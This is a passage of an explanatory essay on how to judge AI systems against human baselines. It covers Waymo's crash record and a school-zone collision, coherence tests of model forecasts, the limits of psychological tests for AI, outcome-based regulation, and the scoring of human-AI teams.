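Waymo has its own model of an ideal driver. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who came out from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact. Waymo said that, in its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Because a car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed,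 a collision at 14 mph would have involved more than five times as much energy as the actual one.

Waymo's comparison puts the human driver in the same situation as its car, so it tests how well each reacts. But a careful driver might have approached more slowly, knowing that parked cars could hide children. If the modelled driver had been going at 10 mph when the child appeared at the same distance, and had braked equally hard, they would have hit the child at about 3 mph or stopped in time, a better result than that of Waymo's car. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, said it would investigate whether the car had shown appropriate caution for a school zone, which is a different test from how quickly it braked.

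### Comparing Waymo with ordinary drivers

Waymo reports that its cars had covered about 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with average drivers covering the same distance in the same cities, they had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse (55 fewer) and 82% fewer in which an airbag inflated (357 fewer). These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 3 serious-injury crashes and 78 airbag crashes, while average drivers would have had about 58 and 435.

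A careful and competent driver would presumably crash less than average, but nobody knows by how much. The table compares Waymo's 78 airbag crashes with the number that hypothetical drivers of different abilities would have had.

| Reduction in the driver's crash rate, relative to average | Driver's airbag crashes over 271 million miles | Waymo's crashes compared with the driver's |
|---|---|---|
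| None | 435 | 82% fewer |
| 50% | 218 | 64% fewer |
| 80% | 87 | 10% fewer |
| 90% | 44 | Nearly 80% more |

A driver would need more than 82% fewer crashes than average to do better than Waymo's cars on this measure. That would be hard for any human, because the figures include crashes that other road users caused. For the same reason, the figures can't show whether Waymo would meet the Law Commissions' standard of never causing an accident. Insurance claims are closer to a measure of fault. The British consultation cites research covering 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers.

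Serious-injury crashes are too rare to distinguish an excellent driver from a slightly better one. Over the distance in which Waymo's cars had three such crashes, a driver with a tenth of the average rate would typically have about six, but would have three or fewer about one time in six by luck. Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars are safer than average drivers, but weak evidence that they are safer than this excellent driver. A small trial would provide even weaker evidence, which is one reason the British draft doesn't set a numerical target.

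RoSPA, a British safety charity, warns that overall comparisons with human drivers can hide differences in drivers' experience and impairment, and in road conditions. Crash rates may also not reflect dangerous behaviour. Waymo's cars could pass a stopped school bus many times without affecting the crash rate if they hit no one. A fleet can therefore be much safer than average drivers while breaking a rule that careful drivers obey.

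### Coherence without an answer key

Some tests do not require a human comparator. Andrews proposes testing AI models against the rules of rational choice, using only the models' own answers. Philosophers dispute whether anyone is obliged to follow those rules, but researchers can measure whether a model follows them either way.

Suppose a model makes the incoherent forecast from earlier, a 70% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain. By its own figures, 70p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 50p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. Anyone who sells the model both tickets collects £1.20 and pays out £1 whether or not it rains. Andrews would score the model by the largest guaranteed profit per pound of total stakes. Here the profit is 20p on stakes of £2, so the score is 0.10, and it can be calculated without knowing whether it rained. De Finetti proved that such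 a profit is possible if and only if the probabilities are incoherent, so if the score is 0, no further test of the same answers can show that they are incoherent.

Researchers have already scored models' purchases on the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). Andrews also describes a test of whether a model's beliefs and preferences work together, since a model might state sensible probabilities and then ignore them when investing. Andrews found no published results for language models on that test.

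People still have to choose the rules. Expected utility theory rules out a preference for known risks over unknown ones, but some people might want an AI system to have that preference under real uncertainty. People also have to judge whether two differently worded problems are really the same. Above all, they have to decide which goals are acceptable, because a coherent model can still have terrible ones. Andrews therefore offers these tests to supplement human feedback, not replace it.

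### Tests designed for AI

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, urge researchers to stop using human psychological and educational tests to evaluate AI. A heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm may display a number, they point out, but the robot has no pulse. Psychologists design a test for a particular population and check that its questions measure the intended trait in those people. In a simple model, a person's answer to question *i* is

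*Xᵢ* = *αᵢ* + *λᵢξ* + *εᵢ*,

where *ξ* is the person's level of the trait, *λᵢ* is how strongly the answer reflects it, *αᵢ* is a constant for that question and *εᵢ* is random error. Two groups' scores are comparable only if the questions work in the same way for both. That means people with the same level of the trait should have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists call this measurement invariance, which is separate from the rule that rewording options shouldn't change a choice.

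Without this check, a model can look human for trivial reasons. Suppose a test asks people to rate the statements "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet" from 1 to 5, and reverses the scoring for the second statement so that high scores always mean extraversion. A model that answers 4 to everything will score 4 and 2, an average of 3. In one sample of people, average scores for five personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model would seem to have an ordinary personality.

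The objection is most serious when a test score is taken as evidence of abilities that the test doesn't measure. A model can pass the bar exam and still invent court cases, so people may be wrong to trust it with legal work because of its score. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases that AI had generated. The objection is much weaker when the test is a realistic sample of the job. A client who needs correct accounts doesn't need to know whether an AI system has the same underlying ability as an accountant.

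Sühr and colleagues describe several open problems in designing tests for AI. Researchers would have to decide which traits are worth measuring in a model, and whether a model is more like one person or a whole population. They would also need a representative sample of models, but many of the thousands available derive from just a few. For now, Sühr and colleagues accept that existing tests are useful for ranking models, as long as nobody treats the scores as measurements of human traits.

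### Measuring outcomes directly

Hospitals can count missed tumours and road authorities can count deaths without deciding what a test score means. Britain aims to cut deaths and serious injuries on its roads by 65% from 2022–24 levels by 2035, and the target is the same whether people or computers are driving. Zerilli and colleagues similarly recommend regular performance checks for both people and machines when the stakes are high, as well as some form of certification.

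The main drawback is that the results come late. When the British government decides whether to allow a car on the road, it can't yet know how many people the car will injure. This is partly why its draft principles focus on how a car behaves. Monitoring can later reveal problems that the tests missed, and the UN rules would require manufacturers to keep reporting how their vehicles perform.

People also have to decide which outcomes matter and how to weigh them. A fleet might reduce total injuries but injure more cyclists. The British draft says self-driving cars should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group, but someone will have to judge what is disproportionate. Someone must also choose an acceptable number of crashes, and the most obvious guide is how often people crash now. Regulators who use outcome measures can therefore end up returning to the human baseline when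 they set the target.

### Scoring people and AI together

Some AI researchers argue that contests between people and AI encourage developers to replace workers, and that tests should instead measure how much people achieve with AI. They suggest an experiment in which programmers fix real bugs in publicly available software. Some would work alone and others with AI, either in real time or by exchanging work. An AI system would also try to fix the bugs by itself. The researchers would measure the quality and speed of the work and how well people judged when to accept the AI's suggestions. They would also test people without AI before and after the session to see whether using it had improved or weakened their skills.

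The AI system that performs best on its own may not be the best partner for its users. Suppose one system makes errors in 10% of cases, but its users can spot and correct nine out of ten of them. Another makes errors in 8% of cases, but its users can't spot any. After corrections, the first system and its users are wrong in 1% of cases, and the second system and its users in 8%.

A team's score depends on its human members, so human inconsistency affects the result. People who are used to working with AI may do much better than newcomers, and researchers must decide whether speed is worth a loss of skill or independence. Team scores are also of limited use for driverless taxis, and the researchers who proposed team scoring would still test such systems alone. But if a doctor and an AI system will read scans together, the accuracy of the pair matters more to patients than which of them is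 more accurate alone.
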